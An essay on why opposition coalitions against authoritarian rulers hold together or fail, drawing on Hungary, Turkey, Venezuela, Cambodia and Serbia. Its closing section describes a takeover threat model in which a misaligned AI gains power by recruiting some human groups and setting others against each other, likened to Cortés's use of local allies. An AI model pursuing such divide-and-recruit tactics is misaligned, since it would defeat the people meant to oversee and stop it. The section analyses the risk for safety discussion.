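Fear of the military probably helped hold the Concertación together at first. Pinochet still commanded the army, and in May 1993 soldiers in combat gear gathered near the presidential palace. The main right-wing parties had supported him in the plebiscite, which made them unattractive partners for the Christian Democrats. But the Concertación won two more presidential elections after Pinochet gave up his command in 1998, so fear cannot fully explain why it lasted. Because these influences operated at the same time in one country, nobody can say how long the alliance would have lasted if one of them had been absent.

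### Do new governments democratize?

Unstable coalitions may also discourage democratic reform. Wahman argues that a new government that expects its partners to defect has a reason to keep the unfair advantages it inherited, because it may need those advantages to win the next election. A party with a clear programme and ties to unions, churches or civic groups risks losing supporters if it abandons its promise of reform, unlike a party that relies on ethnic loyalty or patronage. Reform is also more likely if the old ruling party survives defeat and can hold its successors to account.

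To test this, Wahman compared how democracy scores changed during the terms of newly elected and re-elected governments in competitive authoritarian regimes around the world from 1990 to 2010. In the main analysis, he left out the election year, when a turnover usually raises the scores, and controlled for national income, protests and the initial level of democracy. New governments did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Polity, one of the two democracy indices he used, they did worse.

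The effect of turnovers on democracy depended on how stable the parties were. The study measured instability with the Pedersen index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all parties' shares of seats between two elections. If one party falls from 60 to 40 percent of the seats and its only rival rises from 40 to 60, the index is 0.2. The effect was positive and significant up to an index of 0.48. The estimate became negative at 0.77 but was not significant.

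When a coalition wins, a high score on this measure can reflect a new party name as well as weak parties. If NARC counts as a new party, its 125 of 210 elected seats put Kenya's index for 2002 at 0.60 or more. Treating it as a continuation of its member parties would give a lower figure.

Wahman also compares Kenya with Ghana, where the opposition won in 2000. Both countries had restored multiparty elections in 1992, and in both the ruling party lost for the first time after a president reached his term limit. Ghana's winner was a single party, the New Patriotic Party, which traced its ideas to the 1950s. It relaxed the media laws and gave the electoral commission more independence. Ghana's defeated party won 92 of the 200 seats and remained a strong opposition, whereas in Kenya the leader of the defeated KANU, Uhuru Kenyatta, backed Kibaki for re-election in 2007.

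The comparison supports the argument about durable parties, but some of Ghana's later improvement may have continued a process that began under the old government. Observers had judged the country's 2000 election broadly free and fair, despite a flawed voter register and unequal constituencies.

### Making promises harder to break

Written agreements are most useful when they limit what the winner can legally do. Kenya allows an unusually direct comparison because Kibaki twice agreed to make Odinga prime minister. The first agreement, a 2002 memorandum, failed. International mediators arranged the second after the violence of 2007–08, and parliament wrote the post into the constitution. Kibaki could no longer dismiss Odinga on his own, and Odinga stayed in office until the 2013 election. The law probably helped keep him there, but he was also in a stronger position than in 2002, since his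 party was now the largest in parliament and another breakdown could have restarted the violence.

Kenya's later requirement to register coalition agreements has been less effective. After the 2022 election, the Speaker counted 14 members from four parties in Odinga's coalition towards President Ruto's majority. The High Court did not rule against this until February 2025.

Laws against changing parties protect a coalition from individual defectors. Malaysia adopted one in 2022, under which members of parliament lose their seats if they leave the party for which they were elected. The law doesn't prevent a whole party from changing sides, as BERSATU did in 2020. When six BERSATU members declared support for Anwar's government, their party said they had lost their membership, but in 2024 the Speaker let them keep their seats. Zimbabwe's recalls show that such a law can also help a ruler remove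 opponents.

A partner can also ask for an office from which the president cannot dismiss them, such as speaker of parliament. Niasse, who had once supported Wade, supported Sall in 2012 and this time became speaker, a post he kept for ten years. A speaker still needs the support of the deputies. Sall had held the post himself until 2008, when Wade's majority removed him by shortening the speaker's term.

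Coalition partners have a better reason to wait for their turn in office when the law limits re-election than when they have only a leader's promise. Kibaki and Koštunica both promised to serve short terms but stayed longer. In Chile, the law required presidents to leave at the end of their terms, and in 2000 a Christian Democrat handed the presidency to a Socialist.

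## United oppositions that failed to take power

Many opposition coalitions never form a government. Some lose the vote, as united oppositions did in Hungary in 2022 and Turkey in 2023. Others win but are kept from office, as in Venezuela in 2024, where the opposition won by a wide margin but the government announced a different result and stayed in power.

| | Form of the alliance | Opposition | Ruling side |
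|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary 2022 | Six parties with one list and joint constituency candidates | 34.5%, 57 seats | 54.1%, 135 seats |
| Turkey 2023, runoff | Six parties behind one presidential candidate | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Venezuela 2024, official result | Parties behind a substitute for the barred candidate | 43% | 52% |
| Venezuela 2024, opposition's tally sheets | The same | 67% | 30% |

### Hungary 2022: six parties on one list

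Hungary elects 106 of its 199 members of parliament in single-member constituencies and the other 93 from national lists. Orbán abolished the second round in the constituencies, so a divided opposition could lose almost everywhere. In 2018 his party, Fidesz, won 91 of the 106 constituencies with 49 percent of the vote.

The obvious response was for the opposition parties to agree on one candidate in each constituency but keep separate national lists. In 2020 Orbán's majority prevented this by requiring a party to run candidates in at least 71 constituencies, up from 27, to enter a list (Scheppele 2022, *How Viktor Orbán Wins*). Parties that shared candidates therefore had to share a list too. Six did so, under the name United for Hungary. They ranged from the Socialists and two green parties to Jobbik, which had been on the far right until it began moving towards the centre.

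The alliance held primaries in autumn 2021. In the contest to choose its candidate for prime minister, two mayors finished second and third and agreed that one of them should withdraw to stop the front-runner, but they disagreed over which one until days before the second round. *Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone* (Şar and Ayan Musil, 2026) argues that the dispute made the alliance look paralysed. The mayor who had come third, Péter Márki-Zay, a conservative who belonged to none of the six parties, won the nomination. According to Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Another Landslide in Hungary*, two months of near silence followed while he and the party leaders set up a campaign team.

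Polls before the election of 3 April 2022 put Fidesz ahead by 4 or 5 points, but it won by almost 20. The alliance took 19 constituencies, only four more than the opposition had won while divided. Its list received about 750,000 fewer votes than the separate lists had in 2018, a loss of 28 percent, although turnout had barely changed.

### Why the Hungarian votes did not add up

The electoral system explains Orbán's two-thirds majority better than it explains his victory. Scheppele estimates that Fidesz gained six seats from a rule that credits a party's list with the surplus votes of its winning constituency candidates, and 2.5 more from the postal votes of ethnic Hungarians abroad. Without those seats it would have had about 126, short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution but well above the 100 needed to govern. The opposition may have lost more seats because of unequal constituencies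 and a new law that let people register to vote away from home. Still, Arato notes in *Why We Lost* (2022) that critics of the system estimate it gave Fidesz an advantage of 3 to 5 percent, far less than the opposition's deficit.

Control of the media gave Fidesz another large advantage. Márki-Zay got five minutes on public television, and according to Scheppele, Fidesz spent ten times as much on political advertising as the opposition. *Hungary parliamentary elections and referendum 2022*, a report by the European election-monitoring body ODIHR, described the vote as well run but without a level playing field. But Orbán's allies already controlled most of the media in 2018, when the same six parties together won about 46.5 percent. His allies' control had grown since then, though probably not by enough to explain why the opposition lost more than a quarter of its votes.

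Some opposition politicians blamed their defeat on the war in Ukraine, which began less than six weeks before the election. Orbán promised "peace and security", and friendly media claimed that Márki-Zay would send Hungarian soldiers to fight. Arato thinks the war was decisive when combined with the opposition's talk of "regime change", which let Orbán accuse it of planning a coup.

But many voters had left the opposition before the war could have had much effect. *Hungary election triumph for Viktor Orban is a warning to progressive parties* (Santos and Mercea, 2022) reports a survey of 2,051 Hungarians that began three days before the invasion and ended a week after it. A third of those who had voted for opposition parties in 2018 did not plan to support the alliance, close to the 28 percent it eventually lost. The war may have done more to bring undecided voters to Orbán, which would help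 explain why the polls understated his lead.

Jobbik's supporters were the least willing to follow their leaders. Only half of its 2018 voters planned to back the alliance, and 15 percent preferred Our Homeland, a party founded by Jobbik's more extreme wing. Jobbik's voters were about twice as likely as other opposition voters to say that migrants made Hungary a worse place to live. Orbán had also scheduled an election-day referendum on showing LGBT content to children. Jobbik voted with Fidesz to lift the legal ban on holding the two votes together, while its alliance partners refused. The alliance was also losing liberal voters, as 29 percent of those who had voted for Momentum in 2018 planned to stay at home.

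Aspen Institute Central Europe suggests that a minority of former Jobbik voters switched to Fidesz, while others chose Our Homeland or did not vote. This is more plausible than Scheppele's claim that most switched to Fidesz, which is hard to reconcile with the vote totals. Jobbik had about 1.09 million votes in 2018, so a majority would be at least 545,000 people, but Fidesz gained only about 200,000 votes overall. Our Homeland won about 6 percent, and even if all its voters had supported the alliance, Fidesz would have won by about 54 percent to 40 percent.

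The electoral rules may have hurt the opposition most by forcing incompatible parties onto one list. Separate candidates had split the vote in 2018, but the joint list in 2022 drove away some of the voters it was supposed to combine. Scheppele concluded at the time that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the rules, but in 2026 he lost to a single large party under much the same system.

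### Turkey 2023: a late and disputed candidate

Turkey's opposition came much closer in 2023. Inflation was around 60 percent, and earthquakes in February had killed more than 50,000 people. Some polls showed President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, in power since 2003, losing the May election. The opposition Nation Alliance united the secular Republican People's Party (CHP), the nationalist İYİ Party and four small right-wing parties. The main pro-Kurdish party supported the alliance's presidential candidate without joining it.

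The six parties in Turkey's opposition alliance wrote a 244-page programme but did not choose a joint candidate until ten weeks before the 2023 presidential election, as Gumuscu and Esen (2023) recount in *How Erdoğan's Populism Won Again*. The CHP's leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, wanted the nomination, although his party had done poorly in elections for years. İYİ's leader, Meral Akşener, thought the mayor of Istanbul, Ekrem İmamoğlu, or the mayor of Ankara, Mansur Yavaş, would be stronger. Akşener walked out in early March and returned within days, after the alliance agreed to make both mayors vice-presidents. Nominating İmamoğlu would have been risky, because a court had banned him from politics in late 2022 and his appeal was pending.

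In *Formal yet ineffective opposition coordination under competitive authoritarianism*, Yavuzyılmaz and Esen (2025) ask why some alliances choose strong candidates by transparent procedures and others do not. They argue that the Nation Alliance failed to do so because one partner was much more powerful than the rest and party leaders tightly controlled nominations. The small parties had good reason to please the CHP's leader, because they ran on its parliamentary lists and won nearly 40 seats that way, far more than they could have won alone. The leaders also chose the candidate among themselves, with no primary that could overrule them.

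Overconfidence may have made this worse. Balta and Demiralp compare the opposition's successes in Turkey's 2019 local elections with its defeat in 2023. They argue that as parties become more optimistic about winning, they join alliances more readily but are less willing to nominate a strong leader, because they worry more about how to share power than how to gain it.

The earlier inequality shows how this could happen. A junior partner who expects a post worth 30 points will prefer the candidate most likely to both win (*p*) and keep the promise (*k*). The numbers in the table are invented.

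| | Popular candidate | Trusted candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping the promise | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of winning, as overconfident partners see it | 80% | 70% |
| Value of the promised post to them | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Real chance of winning | 55% | 35% |
| Real value of the promised post | 9.9 | 8.4 |

Coalition partners who overestimate their chances of winning choose the candidate they trust, who will probably lose. If they knew the real odds, they would choose the popular one. Gumuscu and Esen report that opposition elites saw Kılıçdaroğlu as the person best able to hold the alliance together and give up the sweeping powers Erdoğan had built into the presidency.

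It is less certain that another candidate would have won. Kılıçdaroğlu's 45 percent in the first round almost matched the combined parliamentary vote of the parties behind him, so he did not obviously drive their supporters away. A stronger candidate would have had to win over people who voted for the other side in the parliamentary election, in which Erdoğan's alliance kept its majority. Yavaş's nationalist background might also have lost him Kurdish votes. But Erdoğan won the runoff by only 4.4 points, so a candidate who won over about 1.2 million of his voters would have beaten him.

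Erdoğan also had large advantages that did not depend on the alliance's choices. During the campaign, the state broadcaster gave him 32 hours of airtime and Kılıçdaroğlu 32 minutes. He raised pensions and the minimum wage, and showed a doctored video at rallies in which leaders of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a banned militant group, appeared to sing Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign song. Gumuscu and Esen estimate that voting irregularities changed the result by at most two points, which was less than his margin of victory.

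The opposition lost the runoff, unlike in Senegal. Sinan Oğan, an ultranationalist who had come third with 5.2 percent, endorsed Erdoğan. Kılıçdaroğlu courted Oğan's voters by promising to send millions of Syrian migrants home, and Gumuscu and Esen think this alienated some Kurds. Both finalists gained just under 3 points between the rounds, but Kılıçdaroğlu had needed almost all of Oğan's votes.

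Some supporters resented the alliance itself. *How to Lose an Election to Far-Right Populists*, based on interviews with 16 Turkish activists and voters, describes their complaints about "abacus alliances" that put electoral arithmetic before shared principles. The sample is too small to show how common this resentment was, but it does not seem to have stopped many people from voting, since turnout in the runoff was 84 percent.

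### Venezuela 2024: winning the vote without winning office

María Corina Machado won the Venezuelan opposition's primary in October 2023 with more than 90 percent of the vote. The comptroller-general had already banned her from holding office, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in January 2024, keeping her off the ballot. The electoral authorities then prevented her first substitute, the academic Corina Yoris, from registering. In April the opposition parties settled on Edmundo González, a little-known retired diplomat, and Machado campaigned across the country for him.

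In 2024, Venezuela's opposition avoided much of the trouble that Turkey's opposition had. The primary had settled that María Corina Machado led the opposition, and González had no party of his own that he could use to challenge her. Like Faye in Senegal the same year, he could win another politician's voters because everyone knew whose candidate he was.

Venezuelans voted on 28 July 2024. The electoral council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won, eventually giving him 52 percent to 43 for the opposition candidate, Edmundo González. It never published results for individual polling stations. Each voting machine prints a tally sheet, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. Volunteers collected and scanned sheets from more than 80 percent of the machines, and the opposition put them online. The sheets showed González winning by 67 percent to 30.

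The missing sheets could not have put Maduro ahead. If the published sheets covered exactly 80 percent of the votes and every other vote was for him, he would have had 30 percent of the published votes and all of the rest, or 44 percent in total. González would have had about 54 percent.

González had a far larger lead than the No campaign in Chile or Koštunica in Serbia, but Venezuela's military leaders publicly backed Maduro. Senior officers held lucrative positions under him and had reason to fear prosecution if he lost power, so *L* was high and *W* was low in the inequality for commanders. The security forces arrested about 2,000 people after the vote. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

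American forces seized Maduro in a military operation in January 2026, but González did not take office. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president instead. Machado, who had left the country in December 2025, returned on 25 October 2026 after at least seven failed attempts, according to Diamond's *A New Day for Democracy* (2026).

Four days later, Rodríguez promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*, 2026). US-backed talks were aimed at a transition in 2027, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Delcy promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero evita fijar una fecha* (2026). By early December, Rodríguez and Machado were both campaigning for the presidency, although there was still no electoral timetable. Cooperativa's *La desatada campaña presidencial de Delcy Rodríguez y Corina Machado* (2026)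 describes the United States as directing the process in practice. More than two years after the vote, the opposition had still not taken office.

### When a near miss makes things worse

A failed challenge can leave an opposition worse off. Samet calls an election "nearly stunning" when the opposition comes very close to victory but does not take power. After such a result, the ruler knows he could lose the next election, and he still controls the police, the courts and the electoral commission.

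Samet studied 286 authoritarian elections from 1990 to 2022 in which the same leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary by Stanford University's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, reports that 58 of the elections had an opposition coalition and 28 of the 286 ended in a turnover. It also reports that the median coalition won 36 percent of the vote, compared with 13 percent for single parties.

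Samet then looked at elections that the ruler survived. Democracy tended to improve slightly after the opposition did moderately well, perhaps because the ruler made concessions. It declined sharply when the opposition's share approached 50 percent, and the damage lasted for years and grew over time. An opposition that can't win might therefore do best with a moderate share of the vote, though no party can control its share that precisely.

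The gap between 36 and 13 percent almost certainly overstates what coalitions achieve because, as Wahman argued, parties are more likely to unite when a ruler is already weak. The finding about near misses is more original but also has weaknesses. Half of the 58 coalitions won less than 36 percent, and some of the others took power, so fewer than 30 could have come close and lost. A country where the opposition can win 45 percent probably also has fairer elections than most autocracies, which leaves more room for its level of democracy to fall.

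Another difficulty is that official results can be false. In Venezuela's 2024 election, which falls outside Samet's period, the government's figures showed a fairly close defeat for González, who had actually won by more than two to one. If some of the near misses in the data were also stolen victories, the governments may have used repression afterwards to defend the theft.

Samet's evidence on how rulers respond is weaker than the evidence that democracy declines. Near misses were less clearly related to V-Dem's scores for intimidation of the opposition and irregularities at the next election, or to a separate index of physical abuse by the state three years later. CDDRL suggests that rulers may have used other methods, such as restricting access to state media. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any change after a close election could count as a response.

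Even if Samet is right about near misses, uniting may still be worth the risk, depending on the odds. Suppose unity raises an opposition's chance of winning from 10 to 25 percent and its chance of a near miss from 10 to 40 percent. The chance of a near miss then rises twice as much as the chance of winning, so uniting is worthwhile only if a near miss does less than half as much harm as a victory does good. Samet does not advise oppositions to stay divided. In later work, which CDDRL's *Resisting Electoral Authoritarianism* summarises, he finds that the alternatives also carry risks. A stronger party organisation, for example, gives the government lists of members and offices to target.

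### Cambodia, from merger to dissolution

Samet's main case is Cambodia, where Prime Minister Hun Sen had divided his opponents for years. In 2008 the strongest opposition party, led by Sam Rainsy, won only 22 percent of the vote. In 2012 it merged with the smaller Human Rights Party to form the Cambodia National Rescue Party (CNRP). Hun Sen felt secure enough to pardon Rainsy, who was living in exile, shortly before the July 2013 election.

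The new party won 44 percent of the vote to the ruling party's 49, according to *Reassessing Cambodia's Patronage System(s) and the End of Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020). World Politics Review (2015) reported that the new party took 55 of the 123 seats and that the ruling party lost 22. The merger alone cannot explain this result, because the two parties together had won less than 30 percent in 2008. Many of the new votes must have come from people discontented with the government, though voters may also have been more willing to back a party that looked capable of winning.

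The CNRP alleged fraud and refused to take its seats, and security forces attacked its supporters' protests. Hun Sen did not crack down on the party itself at first, and in 2014 he ended the crisis by agreeing to reform the electoral commission. But in 2015 members of his bodyguard beat opposition lawmakers outside parliament, and he withdrew Rainsy's pardon. A government-commissioned survey before the 2018 election found that the opposition had become more popular since 2013, and it did well again in the local elections of June 2017. That September the authorities arrested its new leader, Kem Sokha, and in November the Supreme Court dissolved the party. The ruling party won every seat in the 2018 election.

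The sequence fits Samet's argument, but four years passed between the opposition's narrow loss in 2013 and its dissolution, and Hun Sen made real concessions in between. He may have reacted less to the 2013 result than to new evidence that he would lose in 2018. In that case, any opposition popular enough to threaten him would have been in danger, whether or not it had begun as an alliance. The merger did make his task easier, because a single court ruling was enough to remove both of the original parties.

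## Victories by a single party or list in Turkey, Hungary and Serbia

Hungary's ruling party beat a six-party alliance in 2022, and Turkey's did the same in 2023. Both then lost to a single party, Turkey's in the local elections of March 2024 and Hungary's in the parliamentary election of April 2026. Şar and Ayan Musil argue that opposition voters in each country united behind one credible challenger without waiting for party leaders to agree, and that this challenger was more convincing than the earlier alliance. Their article appeared in July 2026, three months before a student-organised list defeated Aleksandar Vučić's government in Serbia. All three winners were single-list challengers, which attracted most anti-government voters without a formal alliance of parties.

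| | Turkey, 31 March 2024 | Hungary, 12 April 2026 | Serbia, 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At stake | Mayors and local councils | Parliament | Parliament |
| Winner | Republican People's Party (CHP) | Tisza | Student List |
| Result | About 38% to 35% of the vote | 141 of 199 seats | 140 of 250 seats |
| Turnout | About 78% | A national record | 68.8% |
| Ruler's response | Arrests and removal of mayors | Conceded | Conceded |

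### How one party came to dominate

After a party congress replaced Kılıçdaroğlu with Özgür Özel in November 2023, the CHP's new leadership offered to cooperate with İYİ in the local elections, but İYİ refused. Almost every opposition party then ran its own candidates nearly everywhere, although the CHP still coordinated with the main pro-Kurdish party in a couple of large cities. Şar and Ayan Musil think the crowded field helped the CHP, because voters could see that no other opposition party was large enough to beat Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP). The CHP appealed to these voters as the "Türkiye Alliance", although it was the alliance's only member. It won Istanbul and Ankara again and gained ground in conservative cities.

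In Hungary, the old opposition parties blamed one another for their 2022 defeat, and none of them recovered. Early in 2024 a scandal broke over the president's pardon of an orphanage official who had covered up a superior's sexual abuse of children. Péter Magyar, a lawyer and Fidesz insider who had been married to a justice minister who resigned over the affair, broke with the party. He joined a small party, Tisza, and refused to ally with the old opposition, which he accused of complicity in Fidesz's corruption. Hungary's public funding rules favour one large party over a coalition, so the refusal hurt him less than it might have elsewhere.

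Tisza won 141 seats, according to *Explaining Hungary's Paradox*, a commentary from the European Center for Populism Studies. That was enough to amend the constitution. Fidesz and its junior partner fell from 135 seats to 52. Orbán had built an electoral system that heavily rewarded the largest party, and it now worked against him, as Review of Democracy's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) points out.

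### What a single party could do that an alliance could not

A single party does not have to negotiate with partners over its candidate or message. The alliances of 2022 and 2023 negotiated over both for months, often in public, and Şar and Ayan Musil think this made voters doubt that they could govern. The CHP could point to its mayors in Istanbul and Ankara, and promised to extend its "Istanbul Model" of local services to every town it won. Tisza had no record in government, so it had to show its competence by running its campaign well.

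A single party can also leave out the partners the ruler most likes to attack. Erdoğan had accused the 2023 alliance of secretly working with Kurdish militants. In 2024 the pro-Kurdish party ran its own candidates for mayor, and the accusation lost much of its force. Orbán's favourite target was Ferenc Gyurcsány, a former Socialist prime minister who told a closed party meeting in 2006 that his party had been lying "morning, evening, and night". Gyurcsány's later party, the Democratic Coalition, belonged to the 2022 alliance. Magyar dismissed the Democratic Coalition as the "blue Fidesz". He also took conservative positions on migration and avoided arguments about LGBT rights and drugs.

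Finally, Şar and Ayan Musil argue that a single party can appeal to the political centre more believably. The alliances included many different party leaders, but their compromises drove some voters to protest parties. Tisza approached voters directly, largely through the Tisza Islands, local groups that worked outside the usual party branches and reached places where the old opposition had never campaigned. Review of Democracy's *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State* (2026) notes that Tisza brought in new voters, especially young ones, while Fidesz concentrated on its core supporters. Zimelis's *Beating Orbán from the Inside* (2026) puts Tisza's vote at three million. That is about a million more than the alliance's list received in 2022, and more than the alliance's parties had won separately in 2018.

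### How students built a list in Serbia

Serbia's movement began after the canopy of Novi Sad's railway station collapsed on 1 November 2024 and killed 16 people. Many Serbs blamed corruption in public building projects. Students blockaded their universities and made decisions in plenums, assemblies where everyone taking part in a blockade could speak and vote. The government conceded nothing, even after a rally of more than 350,000 people in March 2025. In May the students demanded an early election and said they would run their own list. Dušan Spasojević writes in Review of Democracy's *Going Against the Odds* (2026) that the government put off the vote for almost a year and a half because it believed delay would help it.

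The students used the time to choose 250 candidates. Vreme reports that more than 80 plenums took part. A formula divided the places on the list among six university cities by number of students, with a candidate from each city near the top. At Belgrade's law faculty, students proposed names, discussed them for hours and then voted. The rules excluded students, anyone who had ever belonged to a party in the ruling coalition, and officials of the parliamentary opposition parties, with some exceptions for local officials.

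Any plenum could then object to a name on the draft list, but removing one required more than half of all the plenums. When the students decided to keep this vetting open until they submitted the list, the actress Bojana Maljević withdrew her candidacy, calling permanent vetting a means of political control.

Some opposition politicians wanted a common front. Radomir Lazović, for example, told Vreme that the government's opponents had to work together, though not necessarily on one list. The students kept the parties at a distance. They banned party symbols from their protests and did not let politicians speak, according to Wonkhe, a British website about universities. None of the older opposition parties won a seat.

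The students held people with opposing ideologies together largely by putting off the questions that divided them. They concentrated on demands that most opponents of the government shared, such as independent courts and an end to corruption. They cycled to Strasbourg to petition the European Parliament but did not let anyone carry a European flag at home. They also kept their disagreements private and published their manifesto only hours before campaigning legally had to end.

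The bargaining may have been easier because the students could not become candidates and so had no seats to give up. But they have little control over the people they chose. Candidates were expected to sign a declaration supporting the programme, but the declaration has no legal force because seats in Serbia's parliament belong to individual deputies. If 15 of the list's 140 deputies left, it would lose its majority.

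The movement had no single leader, so the government had no obvious person to discredit or arrest. Andrej Ševo, an activist and researcher, says in ECPS's *Andrej Ševo* (2026) that the government "did not know whom to attack". Vučić invited the list's leading figures to debate him one-to-one, and they refused. Pavle Cicvarić, a student who took part, writes in Journal of Democracy's *How Serbia's Students Defeated a Regime* (2026) that infiltrators had no leadership post to capture. This structure also made decisions slow. Students argued repeatedly over whether to move decisions from the plenums to smaller working groups, which were faster but less representative, and never fully settled the matter.

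They also visited more than 400 towns and villages and recruited over 35,000 poll watchers, according to *Yes, Protest Still Works. Serbia Just Proved It* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), by the former Otpor leader Srdja Popovic.

Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Republička izborna komisija proglasila konačne rezultate izbora u Srbiji* reports 2,354,417 votes for the Student List, which was 53 percent of all ballots cast. Xinhua's *Serbia's student-led list wins parliamentary election with 140 seats* (2026) gives the turnout as 4,441,636 of 6,451,292 registered voters. The Student List won 140 seats, Vučić's list won 103, and parties of the Hungarian, Albanian and Bosniak minorities won the other seven. Ilić's *Studentskoj listi 140 zastupnika, Vučićevom SNS-u 103, Dačićev SPS van parlamenta* (2026) reports that the Socialists, once Milošević's party, lost all their seats.

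Vučić had resigned as president in September to run for prime minister. He conceded on election night, before the official count was complete, because a sample of results showed that he had lost (Meduza's *Serbia's former President Aleksandar Vučić concedes defeat in parliamentary election* (2026)). In late November the transfer of government was still unsettled, and an early presidential election was due on 27 December, according to EconoTimes' *Serbia's Student Movement Wins 140 Seats in National Election* (2026).

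### Another way to unite

Three victories are a small sample, and Şar and Ayan Musil chose their two cases because a single party had won where an alliance had just failed. A fair test would also include all the single parties that ran against authoritarian rulers and lost. In Samet's data, most single parties fell far short of winning.

The Turkish comparison also mixes a presidential race, which the alliance lost in 2023, with local races, which the CHP won in 2024. But a coordinated opposition had already won Istanbul and Ankara in the 2019 local elections. The government had problems of its own in 2024, when turnout was about 6 points lower than in the 2023 runoff. The New Welfare Party, an Islamist party that had supported Erdoğan the year before, also ran separately and won about 6 percent of the vote.

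Wahman's objection to studies of coalitions also applies here. If rulers had become weaker by the time they faced a single challenger, that challenger would look more effective than it was. Hungary went through inflation, economic stagnation and the pardon scandal before the 2026 election. The Serbian result casts doubt on how much campaign discipline matters. The students replaced the candidate at the top of their list days before the campaign, and some of their candidates strayed from the agreed message, but the list still won easily.

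The failure of the alliances may also have helped. Şar and Ayan Musil write that it discredited the very idea of an alliance and left room for a new challenger. In Serbia, an alliance called Serbia Against Violence failed similarly in December 2023, winning only about 24 percent of the vote. If voters give up on the old parties only after watching them lose together, a new party that ran alone a few years earlier might just have split the opposition vote.

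Voters still had to coordinate, even though party leaders did not. If the ruling party has 45 percent of the vote in a constituency and its opponents have 55, the strongest challenger needs about 82 percent of the opposition vote to win. Serbian voters coordinated even more closely. Vučić's list had 39.2 percent in the nearly complete count published in the Government of Serbia's *Latest RIK data*, and the Student List took almost nine in ten of the other valid votes. Many voters had backed the list before they knew who would be on it. A poll taken while the students were still vetting their candidates put it at 44.9 percent, 9 points ahead of Vučić's party.

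These victories show that an opposition can beat an entrenched ruler without a broad alliance of parties, but they are still consistent with the case for unity. In Serbia, opposition votes went overwhelmingly to one challenger. In Democracy in Question?'s *Zsolt Enyedi on the Hungarian Election*, the political scientist Zsolt Enyedi says that Orbán lost partly because a fragmented opposition united. Uniting voters directly avoids the commitment problem, because a challenger does not need to promise posts to leaders whose supporters have already left them. However, it works only if those supporters are willing to leave. In Kenya, most people who voted along ethnic lines were unwilling to leave their leaders, so their votes could hardly have come together without a deal between those leaders.

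### Did an insider bring Orbán down?

Zimelis attributes Orbán's defeat to "the insider who turns" and sees such people as a danger to every authoritarian project. Enyedi (2026), in *Post-illiberal Transitions*, surveyed the illiberal governments that have fallen since 2015 and found that splits in the ruling elite played only a minor role. He argues that these regimes are fairly cohesive and that neither they nor their opponents are inclined to negotiate. Citizen mobilization and economic discontent mattered more, though neither guaranteed a change of government. Oppositions tended to succeed when they connected democracy to everyday material concerns and blamed economic problems on corruption.

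Magyar's case is compatible with this finding, because one man's departure is not a split in the elite, and Fidesz did not break into factions as KANU did in Kenya. In the European Parliament election of June 2024, Magyar beat the old opposition parties by a wide margin but drew few voters from Fidesz, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The rise of Péter Magyar and the future of the illiberal state*. His past probably did help him by making him acceptable to conservatives who would never have voted for the left.

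Serbia supports Enyedi's argument more clearly, since the students won with a list that excluded anyone who had belonged to the ruling parties. Malaysia fits his argument less well, because Najib's defeat in 2018, which his survey includes, followed the departure of Mahathir and other senior figures from the ruling party.

### Why Erdoğan turned to arrests and Orbán did not

Since the local elections of March 2024, Turkey's courts and interior ministry have removed 22 CHP mayors. The most important is İmamoğlu, a likely challenger for the presidency, whom the authorities arrested in March 2025. In Hungary, Orbán never tried to have Magyar arrested, although he had the legal means. Review of Democracy (2026) argues that the emergency powers his government introduced from 2015 made open coercion possible.

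Şar and Ayan Musil attribute the difference mainly to the European Union. Hungary is a small member state, so jailing an opposition leader could have led to court proceedings and the loss of EU funds. Turkey is outside the EU, and European governments need it as a military partner. Erdoğan could therefore expect criticism but few penalties.

EU membership does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Serbia, like Turkey, is not a member, yet Vučić conceded within hours. Spasojević thinks the students' margin was too large for the government to contest. The office at stake also mattered. Erdoğan lost only local governments in 2024, so he still controlled the police and had four years to deal with his rivals before the next presidential election was due. This helps explain why he could retaliate after a defeat, but not why Orbán left Magyar free for two years before the Hungarian election.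 The EU's influence explains that better.

İmamoğlu's corruption trial began on 9 March 2026, with 107 defendants in custody (Hürriyet Daily News, *Istanbul court resumes İmamoğlu trial after 40-day recess*). Prosecutors are seeking a prison sentence of 828 to 2,352 years for him. He began his defence on 14 October, denying the charges and calling the case political (Hürriyet Daily News, *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial*). On 4 December the court kept 37 of the 436 defendants in custody and adjourned until 4 January 2027, according to the pro-government newspaper Yeni Akit (*'İmamoğlu suç örgütü' davası 4 Ocak'a ertelendi*, 2026).

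Another court ruled against the CHP's renewal itself, sentencing İmamoğlu and eight others to two years and one month in prison for rigging votes at the 2023 congress that elected Özel. The court's reasons became public on 30 November (TGRT Haber's *Kurultay davasında gerekçeli karar açıklandı* (2026)). By October 2026 the main opposition force was the New Party. bianet's *İmamoğlu* (2026) identifies İmamoğlu as that party's mayor of Istanbul and as a jailed presidential candidate. When opposition voters unite behind one party and one popular politician, they give a ruler who controls the courts clear targets for prosecution.

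## What this record can teach about an AI that divides people

Some writers on AI safety worry that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, could gain power by dealing separately with people who might have stopped it together. Such a system would still need human help as long as people own the computers, run the power stations and command the armies. It could therefore benefit from recruiting some groups and turning others against each other. No study of elections tests this idea, so the parallels below between opposition coalitions and people facing an AI are inferences.

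### The argument for concern

Kokotajlo (2020) made an early version of the argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look less like a war between humans and robots than one between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers", in which the advisers end up in charge. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, says the cases are suggestive but not proof.

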